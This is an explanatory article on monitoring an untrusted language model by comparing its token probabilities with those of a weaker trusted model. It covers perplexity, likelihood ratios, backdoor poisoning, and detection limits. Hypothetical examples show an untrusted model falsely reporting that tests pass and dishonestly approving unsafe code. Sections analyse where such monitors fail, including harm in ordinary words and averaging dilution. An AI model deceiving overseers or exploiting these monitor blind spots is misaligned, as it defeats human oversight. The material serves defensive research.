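# Likelihood disagreement between trusted and untrusted language models as a monitoring signal

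## What is likelihood disagreement, and why use it to monitor a model?

Likelihood disagreement is the difference between the probabilities that two language models assign to the same text. Language models work by predicting text, so each can calculate how probable a passage is, even one that another model wrote. Some researchers have proposed using these probabilities for monitoring. A company that runs a powerful model it does not fully trust could have a second model that it does trust, usually a weaker one, score the first model's output. If the trusted model assigns a very low probability to some output, the gap between the two models' probabilities might be a warning.

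Likelihood disagreement is appealing partly because nobody has to specify in advance what misbehaviour looks like. However, a weak model may also assign low probabilities to harmless text that is clever or depends on facts the model never learned. Most of the difficulty with the method comes from distinguishing such text from misbehaviour.

### From probabilities to perplexity

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are short pieces such as common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. At each position, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax exponentiates each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words.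 The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The system writes by drawing one token from this distribution, adding it to the text and repeating. When it scores existing text, it instead looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next.

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant what to do with customers' login details, and it gives the dangerous advice "Store the password in plaintext", meaning without encryption. In this example, the assistant is the untrusted model, a second model is the trusted one, and each word is one token. The probabilities in this table are invented.

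| Token | Untrusted model: probability (surprisal) | Trusted model: probability (surprisal) | Difference in surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store | 0.20 (1.61) | 0.20 (1.61) | 0.00 |
| the | 0.60 (0.51) | 0.50 (0.69) | 0.18 |
| password | 0.50 (0.69) | 0.50 (0.69) | 0.00 |
| in | 0.40 (0.92) | 0.40 (0.92) | 0.00 |
| plaintext | 0.30 (1.20) | 0.002 (6.21) | 5.01 |
| Whole reply | 0.0072 (4.93) | 0.00004 (10.13) | 5.19 |

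Each probability is conditional on the user's question and the words before it, so multiplying down a column gives the probability of the whole reply. These products quickly become tiny, so the usual practice is to work with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum. The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities. For this reply, it is −4.93 under the untrusted model and −10.13 under the trusted one. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in nats here because the logarithms are natural. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds 0.69 nats.

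Long texts have lower log-likelihoods than short ones because they contain more tokens. Perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token, corrects for this. It is 2.7 for the untrusted model and 7.6 for the trusted one, so on average the trusted model was as uncertain at each step as if it had been choosing among 7.6 equally likely tokens. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that *log-probability*, *surprisal* and *perplexity* are transformations of one underlying quantity, though they can look like rival measures in the literature.

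The choice among them still matters, because averaging can hide a short harmful passage. Almost all of the disagreement in the example comes from one word. If the same five words appear in a 500-token reply on which the two models otherwise agree, the 5.19 nats average about 0.01 per token, and the trusted model's perplexity on the full reply is only about 1% higher than the untrusted model's. Looking at single tokens avoids that problem, but an isolated spike in surprisal may only mean that sampling happened to pick an improbable token. Any model's distribution has a long tail of odd tokens, each improbable, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that together they carry enough probability for random sampling to pick one fairly often.

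### Why a weaker model might help

The untrusted model is the one whose outputs are being monitored. It is usually the more capable of the two, and it may be deceptive or have a hidden fault. The trusted model is the baseline for comparison. These terms come from AI control, a field that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their operators. In *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models*, Shlegeris (2023) called a model trusted only if it was too incompetent to plan a deception. Developers in this field usually ask the trusted model for a suspicion rating instead of reading its probabilities.

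A model is trusted only with respect to a particular fault. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) considered it impractical to obtain a provably clean model, so *CLEANGEN*, their defence against tampered models, requires only that the same attacker has not compromised both the trusted and untrusted models.

Li and colleagues' work on backdoors also gives the clearest reason to expect a gap. A backdoor is behaviour that training has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or symbol. In the attacks they studied, the attacker takes a small fraction of the examples used to fine-tune a model, inserts the trigger into the instructions and replaces the proper responses with the ones the attacker wants. The resulting model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Li and colleagues observed that it then gives the attacker's tokens very high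 probabilities, while a model that never trained on the poisoned examples still gives them low ones. For this gap to appear, the second model only has to lack the poisoned training, and it needs no special insight into security or malice.

The argument is looser for deception. In a 2025 post on hidden reasoning, Ivanova, Wong and colleagues started from the idea that if a strong model does part of its reasoning without writing it down, the steps it does write will seem to jump, and a smaller model will predict them less well. They also suggested that a small trusted model might assign low probability to written-out scheming because it is given only an innocent task and small models almost never scheme themselves. They presented the perplexity version of their method as a first filter that uses few resources and selects cases for more intensive review.

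Neither argument covers every kind of harm. Suppose a model reports "All tests pass" when they did not. A weak model may give this lie a high probability because its words are ordinary. Disagreement can also be a false alarm. If the last word of the password example were "Vault", the name of a real program for storing secrets, a trusted model that had rarely seen the name might still give it a probability of 0.002. The figures in the table would then stay the same, although the advice would now be sensible. The capability gap, which is the difference in skill or knowledge between the two models, produces this kind of disagreement when nothing is wrong.

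### Three scores and what they require

Researchers have combined the two models' probabilities in various ways. Three scores cover most of the work on the subject.

| Score | Calculation | What it requires from the untrusted model | Tokenizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted model's perplexity | Exponential of the trusted model's average surprisal per token | The output text | May differ |
| Log-likelihood ratio | Untrusted model's log-likelihood minus the trusted model's | The output text and the probability of each token in it | Must match for token-by-token comparison |
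| Perplexity normalised by cross-perplexity | Logarithm of perplexity divided by logarithm of cross-perplexity | The output text, if two other models do the scoring; otherwise its full distribution at every position | Must match |

The simplest measure of disagreement is the trusted model's perplexity. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) call it cross-model perplexity and use it to look for wrong answers. In their example, Llama-3-8B is asked what year the United States entered the Second World War and confidently answers 1942 (the right answer is 1941). A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, scores the question and answer together and gives the token "1942" a low probability. Without the question, it would have little basis for preferring one year to another.

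The log-likelihood ratio also uses the probability that the untrusted model assigned to its own output. In the password example it is −4.93 minus −10.13, or about 5.2 nats, so the untrusted model assigned the reply about 180 times the probability that the trusted model did. The subtraction is meant to cancel whatever makes a text improbable to both models, though how well it does so depends on how the two differ. Analysts can also compute the ratio one token at a time, as Li and colleagues do when they divide the untrusted model's probability for each token by that of a less capable reference model. For "plaintext" the result would be 150.

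Cross-perplexity measures how improbable one model's next-token predictions are, on average, according to a second model reading the same text. It estimates how surprising a passage should be, regardless of which tokens the writer chose. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) divides a passage's perplexity by its cross-perplexity to detect machine-written text. Both scoring models were openly available Falcon models, and neither had to be the model that wrote the text. A monitor could therefore compute this score using two trusted models and only the untrusted model's output.

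All three take little compute because they only score text and don't generate any. A model that writes 500 tokens has to run its network about 500 times, since each token depends on the ones before it. When the text already exists, a single run over all of it, called a forward pass, gives the probabilities at every position. Gorbett and Jana estimate that methods that make the second model write something use ten to a hundred times as much compute per query.

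If a transcript is longer than the trusted model can take in at one time, the monitor has to score it in pieces, and how it cuts the pieces changes the result. *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a Hugging Face documentation page, gives an example in which the older model GPT-2 has a perplexity of 19.44 on a standard test text when the pieces do not overlap. On the same text, the perplexity drops to 16.44 when the pieces overlap, because the model then has more context for most tokens. An alarm threshold set using one method would therefore produce false alarms or missed detections if used with the other.

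Tokenizers cause a similar problem. One tokenizer may treat "plaintext" as a single token while another splits it into "plain" and "text", so the columns of the table above no longer line up. Perplexity is averaged per token, so Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing the perplexities of two models that split text very differently. Total log-likelihoods remain roughly comparable because they are computed over the same string. The problem disappears if the monitor uses only the trusted model's perplexity, so Gorbett and Jana could freely pair models from different developers. Li and colleagues needed the token-level ratio, so they built their reference model from one with the same tokenizer as the model they were checking.

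The harder constraint on the ratio is access to the untrusted model's probabilities. Its developer has them, and so does anyone who runs an open-weight model. Outsiders who use a model through an API, the interface through which companies sell access, often do not. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that among the three big closed families, only OpenAI's GPT models still returned log-probabilities across several releases. Anthropic's Claude never had, and Google's Gemini stopped at version 3.1 Pro. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tested the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, and found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned log-probabilities on request.

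Even those endpoints list only the 5 to 20 most probable tokens at each position, too few to compute an exact cross-perplexity. The values also vary between identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and got different log-probabilities from one request to the next, which they attribute to other users' traffic on the same machines and to differences in hardware. And some closed APIs return probabilities for text the model is generating but not for text a user supplies, according to *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026). A live monitor can still use these APIs if it saves the probabilities as the model writes, but an investigator who has only a stored transcript cannot recover them. For the most capable closed models, the ratio is therefore mostly a tool for the developer or for someone with the developer's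 cooperation.

### Measuring whether a score works

To turn a score into a detector, we choose a threshold and flag every case that scores above it. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never reduces either.

Suppose two harmful replies have log-likelihood ratios of 5.2 and 1.0, and three ordinary replies have ratios of 0.3, 0.8 and 2.0. With a threshold of 3, the detector flags one of the two harmful replies and no ordinary ones, so the true-positive rate is 50% and the false-positive rate is zero. With a threshold of 0.9, it flags both harmful replies but also flags one of the three ordinary ones.

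Researchers usually compare scores using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The five replies above form six such pairs, and the harmful reply scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would give 1.

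A detector can have a good AUROC and still be useless, because AUROC averages over thresholds that no one would use. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% raises 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless replies; at 0.01% it raises 100. Hans and colleagues were concerned about people being falsely accused of passing off machine text as their own, so they chose 0.01% as their standard and reported how much machine text their detector caught at that rate. They also found that a detector's AUROC often did not predict how much it would catch at false-positive rates below 1%.

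## What does the ratio of two models' likelihoods measure?

The log-likelihood ratio has a stronger theoretical justification than the trusted model's perplexity, because the Neyman-Pearson lemma (1933) shows that no test distinguishes two known sources better than a likelihood ratio test. The lemma would apply directly to monitoring if the two sources were harmful text and harmless text, but a monitor has an untrusted model and a trusted model instead. Their ratio can detect harm only to the extent that the trusted model matches what the untrusted model would write if nothing were wrong with it.

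### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Suppose a text came from one of two sources, P or Q, and we know the probability that each source gives to every possible text. We want to flag texts from P without flagging more than, say, 10% of the texts from Q. Neyman and Pearson (1933) proved that the best rule is to flag a text x if its likelihood ratio, P(x)/Q(x), is above a threshold. No other rule with the same false-positive rate has a higher true-positive rate.

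The reason is easiest to see when only a few texts are possible. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Reply | Probability under P | Probability under Q | Ratio P/Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.10 | 3.5 |

Flagging a reply adds its probability under Q to the false-positive rate and its probability under P to the true-positive rate. The ratio of P to Q is therefore the increase in the true-positive rate per unit of false-positive rate. If the false-positive rate can be at most 10%, we can flag either C or D, but not both. Flagging D catches 35% of the texts from P, while flagging C catches only 5%, even though the two replies are equally improbable under Q. A monitor that used only Q's probabilities, such as one based on the trusted model's perplexity alone, would have no basis for choosing between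 them.

### The plain ratio tests authorship

A monitor computes the ratio with the untrusted model as P and the trusted model as Q. By the lemma, this ratio is the best possible test of which of the two models wrote a text, but in monitoring we already know which one did.

Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, proved a version of this result in which Q is the distribution of human writing. The ratio is then the optimal test of whether a given model wrote a text. Under idealised assumptions about training, it is also the optimal test of whether the text was in the model's training data. This second result suggests that a high ratio may have a harmless cause. For example, if the untrusted model has memorised a software licence that the trusted model never saw, the ratio will be high when it quotes the licence.

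The log-likelihood ratio averages 0.25 nats if source P writes the replies in the table above, and −0.20 nats if source Q writes them. The average over P's own texts is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q, and Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback Leibler information* gives the general formula. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. An untrusted model's own outputs will therefore have a positive log-likelihood ratio on average whenever the model differs from the trusted one in any way, including by being better.

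This average also grows with length, because the tokens' contributions add up. Suppose harmless replies average 0.1 nats per token. A harmless reply of 500 tokens then averages 50 nats. At that value, the untrusted model gives the reply about 5 × 10²¹ times the probability that the trusted model does, which is overwhelming evidence that the untrusted model wrote it rather than the trusted one, but not evidence that the reply is harmful.

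### When a ratio can detect harm

To connect the ratio to harm, we need to describe what the untrusted model would write if it were benign. Let g(x) be the probability that a benign model with the same abilities would give to a reply x, and let m(x) be the probability of x when the model is misbehaving. Suppose the untrusted model misbehaves in a fraction ε of its replies to a given prompt. Its distribution u is then a mixture:

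u(x) = (1 − ε) · g(x) + ε · m(x)

By the lemma, the best way to separate harmful replies from benign ones is to threshold m(x)/g(x). The monitor cannot compute this, because m would require it to know in advance what the misbehaviour looks like. Dividing the mixture by g, however, gives

u(x)/g(x) = (1 − ε) + ε · m(x)/g(x)

The right-hand side increases with m/g, so ranking replies by u/g gives the same order as ranking them by m/g, and any threshold on one corresponds to a threshold on the other. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) uses this argument to show that a detector can be optimal against any kind of abnormal data without labelled examples of it. This holds even if ε is unknown, as long as it is above zero. The result is the best formal support for the idea that a monitor can catch misbehaviour nobody has described.

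If g were perfect, even a modest ratio would be alarming. Suppose ε is 1% and a reply is 100 times as probable under misbehaviour as under benign behaviour. Then u/g is 0.99 + 1 = 1.99, and the chance that the reply came from the harmful part of the mixture is 1/1.99, or about 50%. A benign model's skill could not produce this ratio, because g already includes that skill.

The formula also shows why backdoors are a favourable case. The fraction ε depends on the prompt. When a prompt contains the trigger, ε is close to 1, so u/g is almost as large as m/g. If a model instead misbehaves at random in one reply out of 1,000, m/g has to be about 9,000 before u/g reaches 10. Long replies can reach that value because the ratios of their tokens multiply.

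When ε is small, though, a detector that is slightly worse than the best possible one on the surrogate task can be much worse on the real task. The surrogate task here is to separate the untrusted model's replies from those of a benign model. Blanchard and colleagues' theorem implies that, at the same false-positive rate, the shortfall on the real task is 1/ε times as large. With ε = 1%, if a detector misses half a percentage point more of the untrusted model's replies than the best possible detector, it misses 50 percentage points more of the harmful ones.

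The trusted model might also misbehave occasionally. Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017), in *Classification without labels*, studied this kind of problem in particle physics, where they wanted to separate particle jets started by quarks from those started by gluons but had only mixed samples. They proved that the ratio of two mixtures still ranks cases correctly if both contain the same two components and the first contains more of the component being sought. Suppose the untrusted model misbehaves in 1% of replies and the trusted model misbehaves in the same way in 0.1%. A reply that is 1,000 times as probable under misbehaviour as under normal behaviour then gets a ratio of 5.5, and no reply can get a ratio above 10. If the trusted model were clean, the same reply would get 11. If both models misbehave in the same way equally often, every reply gets a ratio of 1, so the ratio cannot reveal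 misbehaviour. This is why Li and colleagues required that the same attacker had not compromised both models.

### The capability gap

Nobody has g. A benign model with exactly the untrusted model's abilities would solve the monitoring problem, since the company could simply deploy it. Research on out-of-distribution text has a similar difficulty: Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, note that one of the distributions in the ideal ratio is unavailable and use a proxy for it. In monitoring, the trusted model t takes the place of g, and the logarithm of the ratio splits into two terms:

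log(u/t) = log(u/g) + log(g/t)

The term log(u/g) is the signal, and it is zero everywhere if the untrusted model is benign. The term log(g/t) is the capability gap, which is generally not zero even then. The gap is positive where a benign strong model would be more likely to write the text than the trusted model, and this causes false alarms like the one over "Vault" in the password example. The gap can also be negative, such as when an untrusted model inserts a coding error that a strong benign model would rarely make but weak models often make. If u/g is 10 and g/t is 1/10 for that error, the gap cancels the signal and the monitor measures a ratio u/t of 1.

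Physicists who look for new particles have the same problem. *Accurate and robust methods for direct background estimation in resonant anomaly detection* (2024) describes a search that uses a classifier trained to tell real collision data from a template of ordinary background events. If the data contain no new particle and the template has the same distribution as the true background, the classifier should do no better than guessing. If the two distributions differ, the classifier can learn the template's errors.

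The next table compares three tokens, again with invented probabilities.

| Token | Untrusted model | Trusted model | Ratio | Log ratio (nats) | Trusted model's surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful word in a security answer | 0.8 | 0.01 | 80 | 4.38 | 4.61 |
| The correct name in an answer about an obscure fact | 0.9 | 0.03 | 30 | 3.40 | 3.51 |
| A digit in a random reference number | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

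The two models' surprisals cancel for a random digit. A random ten-digit number adds 23 nats to the trusted model's total surprisal but leaves the ratio unchanged, which is an advantage over using the trusted model's perplexity.

The obscure fact is a false alarm. A benign strong model would also give the correct name a probability of about 0.9, so all 3.40 nats come from the capability gap. If that benign model would give the harmful word a probability of 0.01, all 4.38 nats on that word are signal. The monitor measures only the totals, so it can't tell these two cases apart by their cause. A ratio threshold between 30 and 80 would separate these two tokens, but a rarer name, to which the trusted model gave 0.003, would have a ratio of 300 and be flagged.

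Harmless disagreement is common in practice. *R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) measured it for two reasoning models in the DeepSeek R1 family, with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. They checked whether the smaller model's most probable next token matched each of 7.6 million tokens that the larger model had written in response to questions about mathematics, code and general knowledge. Where the tokens differed, the larger model finished the sentence from each one, and another language model judged whether the difference changed the meaning or reasoning.

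| Task | Different top token | Difference changes the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Code | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| Question answering | 20.2% | 9.7% |
| All | 10.8% | 4.9% |

At the overall rate, a 500-token reply would contain about 25 positions where the small model would have generated something materially different. Not all of these would look suspicious, because a different top token does not always mean a high ratio. The small model was trained partly to imitate a larger model's reasoning, so a trusted model from another developer might disagree more often. The rate for question answering, which depends more on factual knowledge, is over three times the rate for mathematics, so an alarm threshold that suits one kind of task may be wrong for another.

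Fu and colleagues also found that rare tokens were more likely to cause meaningful differences. The small model's entropy, which measures how spread out its predictions are, was on average 3.8 times as high at positions with meaningful differences as elsewhere. This suggests that a monitor could give a surprising token less weight when the trusted model's predictions were spread out, and more weight when they were concentrated on other tokens. Normalising by cross-perplexity makes a similar adjustment. This adjustment would not help where the trusted model assigns high probability to a wrong prediction.

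One method of generating better text favours tokens with high ratios. *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) describes using a strong "expert" model and a weak "amateur" model, and choosing at each step the token for which the expert's log-probability exceeds the amateur's by the most. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the subtraction removes generic patterns and leaves the expert's distinctive knowledge and reasoning, which makes the output more factual and coherent. So a developer trying to improve a model's answers might maximise the same quantity that a monitor would treat as a warning.

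In contrastive decoding, the ratio alone can favor implausible tokens. If the expert model gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the amateur gives it 0.00001, the ratio is 100, although the token is very unlikely under both models. The method therefore considers only tokens whose probability under the expert is at least a set fraction of the expert's highest token probability. A monitor could use the same filter to ignore odd tokens sampled by chance, but it would then also ignore harmful tokens to which the untrusted model gave a low probability.

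Using a stronger trusted model would shrink the capability gap. Hans and colleagues found that their detector of machine-written text worked best when its two models were very close in performance, whereas contrastive decoding works best when the second model is very weak. Monitoring is closer to detection, since the trusted model is supposed to stand in for g. However, Shlegeris's reason for trusting a model was that it was too incompetent to plan a deception, and this reason weakens as the model's abilities approach those of the untrusted one.

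### Harm in ordinary words

Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so if the trusted model gives a token a probability of t, the ratio for that token is at most 1/t. If the trusted model gives a harmful token a high probability, the ratio is therefore small even when the untrusted model gives that token a probability near 1.

Suppose the untrusted model reviews proposed code changes and ends each review with "safe" or "unsafe". The trusted model cannot follow the code well enough to judge, so it gives each word a probability of 0.5. The log ratio for the verdict is therefore at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. An honest, competent reviewer would give the correct verdict a probability of 0.99.

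| Case | Untrusted model's probability of "safe" | Honest reviewer's probability of "safe" | Signal, log(u/g) | Capability gap, log(g/t) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safe change, honestly approved | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| An unsafe change, dishonestly approved | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.60 | −3.91 | 0.68 |

The totals are identical, so no threshold can separate the honest approval from the dishonest one. A trusted model that could evaluate the code would make the lie detectable, because it would also give "safe" a low probability in the second case. The failure comes from the trusted model's inability to evaluate the code, so a more sensitive formula for combining the same two probabilities would not fix it.

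The rest of the review may be more informative than the verdict. To justify a false verdict, the untrusted model might have to misdescribe what the code does, and the trusted model may assign some of those descriptions a low probability. But if the trusted model cannot check the claims in the justification either, their wording may look as ordinary as the verdict.

### Adding, averaging or taking the maximum

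To score a whole reply, a monitor has to combine the log ratios of its tokens. If the monitor had g, then by the lemma, the best score would be their sum, which is the log-likelihood ratio of the full text. With a real trusted model, the sum also includes the capability gap, which adds up over every token. If that gap averages 0.1 nats per token, a harmless reply of 1,000 tokens totals 100 nats on average. A 500-token reply with a seriously harmful passage may well total less, so a fixed threshold on the sum mostly flags long replies.

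Averaging removes most of this dependence on length, but brings back the dilution seen in the password example. Suppose five tokens in a 500-token reply have a ratio of 80, or 4.38 nats each, and the others average 0.1 nats. The five tokens raise the mean from 0.1 to about 0.143. If the log ratios of individual tokens are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the means of harmless replies of this length have a standard error of 1/√500, or about 0.045, so the five tokens raise the mean by roughly one standard error. If the means are normally distributed, the AUROC is about 0.75, and a threshold that catches half of replies like this one would also flag about 17% of harmless ones.

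Averaging over shorter stretches of text dilutes the signal less. If all five tokens fall within the same 50-token passage, they raise its mean by about three standard errors. In a 5,000-token transcript, they would raise the overall mean by only 0.3 standard errors. A monitor could therefore score passages separately, but each extra score would be another chance for a false alarm.

Taking the maximum avoids dilution but is sensitive to isolated gaps in the trusted model's knowledge. If one harmless token in 1,000 has a ratio of at least 80, 39% of harmless 500-token replies contain at least one such token. For a threshold of 80 to flag only 1% of harmless replies of this length, only about one harmless token in 50,000 could have a ratio that high.

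Requiring several high ratios in the same reply is a compromise. If one in 1,000 harmless tokens had a ratio of at least 80, independently of the others, only about 0.02% of harmless 500-token replies would contain five or more such tokens. The true share is probably higher, because harmless high ratios will often occur together, just as harmful ones might. For example, an answer about an obscure medicine is likely to contain several names and figures to which the trusted model assigns low probability.

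### Limits on any detector

No monitoring score can separate harmful from harmless text if the two have nearly the same distribution. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much two distributions differ. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same text. In the four-reply example, the TV between P and Q is 0.25, because reply D has a probability of 0.35 under one and 0.10 under the other, and no set of replies has a larger difference.

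*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves that the AUROC of any detector satisfies

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The bound follows from the definition of TV. A detector flags some set of texts, so its true-positive rate cannot exceed its false-positive rate by more than TV. If we plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, the best possible curve starts at TV, rises with slope 1 and levels off at 1. The area under that curve is the right-hand side of the formula. In the four-reply example, the bound is 0.72 and the area for the likelihood ratio is 0.67.

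The theorem applies to any two distributions. The paper uses human and machine text, but a monitor needs to distinguish harmless replies, g, from harmful ones, m. If the TV between g and m is below 0.2, no detector can reach an AUROC of 0.7. To catch 90% of harmful replies while flagging 1% of harmless ones, the TV must be at least 0.89. These limits apply even to a monitor that knows both distributions exactly. A monitor that must use a trusted model in place of g will usually do worse.

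Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound for a single text but argue that it is too pessimistic when a detector has many texts. Their example is a social media account run by either a person or a bot. Each post may be ambiguous, but the evidence accumulates if all the posts come from the same kind of author. As the number of independent samples grows, the TV between the two possible collections approaches 1 exponentially fast. Reliable detection takes on the order of 1/TV² samples, where TV is the value for a single sample, so about 100 posts if that value is 0.1. The best detector is again a likelihood ratio, this time over the whole collection.

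This answer helps a monitor judge a model more than it helps judge a particular output. Suppose we want to know whether a model is benign or misbehaves in 1% of its replies. The TV between u and g is at most 0.01, so the AUROC from one reply is at most about 0.51, and the 1/TV² estimate suggests we might need around 10,000 replies. If harmful replies are unmistakable, about 300 replies are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But neither calculation helps a monitor decide whether to block a particular reply.

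With many samples, a monitor can also detect harm expressed in ordinary words. Blanchard and colleagues point out that a single abnormal case looks normal if it falls where normal cases are common, but many such cases make the data more concentrated there than they should be. In the code-review example, one "safe" is not suspicious, but 95 approvals out of 100 would be if an honest reviewer would have approved about 50. To notice this, the monitor needs to know the honest approval rate for those changes.

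Without a baseline of this kind, collecting more text can mislead, because the effect of the capability gap accumulates along with the signal. With enough replies, a likelihood-ratio test can show with near certainty that a harmless untrusted model differs from the trusted one.

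## Why is one model's likelihood not enough?

A monitor that uses only the trusted model's perplexity assumes that a model gives unusual text a low probability. Researchers in out-of-distribution detection, which tries to recognise inputs from a different source than a model's training data, once made the same assumption. They found that it can fail completely, and most of their remedies compare the model's likelihood with a second likelihood.

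### When foreign data looks more probable

Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, wanted to know when an industrial neural network could be trusted in routine use. He proposed fitting a probability model to the network's training inputs and treating any new input with a low density (the equivalent of probability for continuous data) as a warning, because a low density was supposed to mean that the network had seen few similar examples. He tried the method on a system for monitoring oil flow in pipelines.

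Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the idea on modern image models. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks, then had it score SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They measured surprisal in bits per dimension, which averages over an image's pixel values much as perplexity averages over tokens. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits, but the house numbers averaged only 2.39. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits, which means the model gave a typical house number about 2^3,300 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

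Two other kinds of image model had the same problem, and averaging five separately trained copies of Glow did not fix it. A model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood, so the effect ran in only one direction.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by saying that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but the values in SVHN's images of house numbers vary less, so they stay closer to the centre of the distribution, where the density is high. When the researchers made images greyer, which moves every pixel value towards the middle, the likelihood rose. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood.

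*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) argues that it isn't paradoxical for foreign data to get higher likelihoods than home data, and that this can happen even with a perfect model. Suppose the home data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the foreign data have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1. Under the true home distribution, the average log density is −1.42 for home data and −0.92 for foreign data.

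A text can have a high likelihood and still be unusual. Imagine a source that writes 1,000 letters, each of which is A with probability 90% and B otherwise. Its most probable text is 1,000 As, with a log-likelihood of −105, while its ordinary texts contain about 100 Bs and average −325. The source would write the all-A text less than once in 10^45 attempts, yet a monitor that flags only low likelihoods would pass it. Similarly, a reply that repeats one stock phrase could get a lower perplexity than any normal reply.

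Zhang and Wischik think low likelihood is a reasonable test for outliers, meaning cases that are unusual for their source. But they object to using it to tell two sources apart, because a different source may produce nothing that looks like an outlier.

### Dividing by a background model

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in genetics. A program that identifies bacteria from DNA will often encounter species that nobody had discovered when it was trained, and it may confidently assign them to a known group. Ren and colleagues trained a model on ten known classes of bacteria to predict DNA sequences letter by letter. When they used its likelihoods to detect 60 classes discovered after 2016, the AUROC was only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of letters that were G or C, which can be similar in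 unrelated bacteria.

They treated each input as a mixture of background, such as overall letter composition or the black area around a digit, and the patterns that distinguish the home data. They trained a second model with the same design on the same data, after randomly replacing typically 10–20% of the letters or pixels. This noise destroys the distinctive patterns but leaves much of the background intact. They then subtracted the second model's log-likelihood from the first model's.

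The invented numbers below show how the subtraction works. The foreign sequence has the higher likelihood under the main model because its background is easier to predict. Both models predict that background equally well, so the subtraction removes its effect.

| Sequence | Background, either model | Distinctive part, main model | Distinctive part, background model | Main model's total | Log ratio |
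|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | −300 | −40 | −60 | −340 | 20 |
| Foreign | −250 | −65 | −62 | −315 | −3 |

In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the correction turned near-total failure on images into near-total success, but it helped much less with DNA.

| Home data | Foreign data | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.089 | 0.994 |
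| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| Known bacteria | Newly discovered bacteria | 0.626 | 0.755 |

On the DNA data, the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 80% was still 47%, down from 66%. Classes genetically closer to the known bacteria tended to be harder to detect. Ren and colleagues also used other foreign data to choose the amount of noise, though they report that simulated foreign data can be used instead.

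The background cancels only if both models predict it about equally well. Ren and colleagues were able to arrange this by giving both models the same design and nearly the same data. A trusted model that is weaker than the untrusted one will probably predict ordinary grammar and formatting less well, so some of the background will remain in the ratio because of the capability gap.

### Subtracting complexity

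Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, suspected that the likelihood an image model assigns mostly reflects how simple the image is. They simplified images of random noise in stages by averaging neighbouring pixels, and the likelihood rose as they did so. They then measured the complexity of ordinary images by their file size after standard compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was stronger than −0.9, so file size alone would have detected images unlike the training data about as well as the models did.

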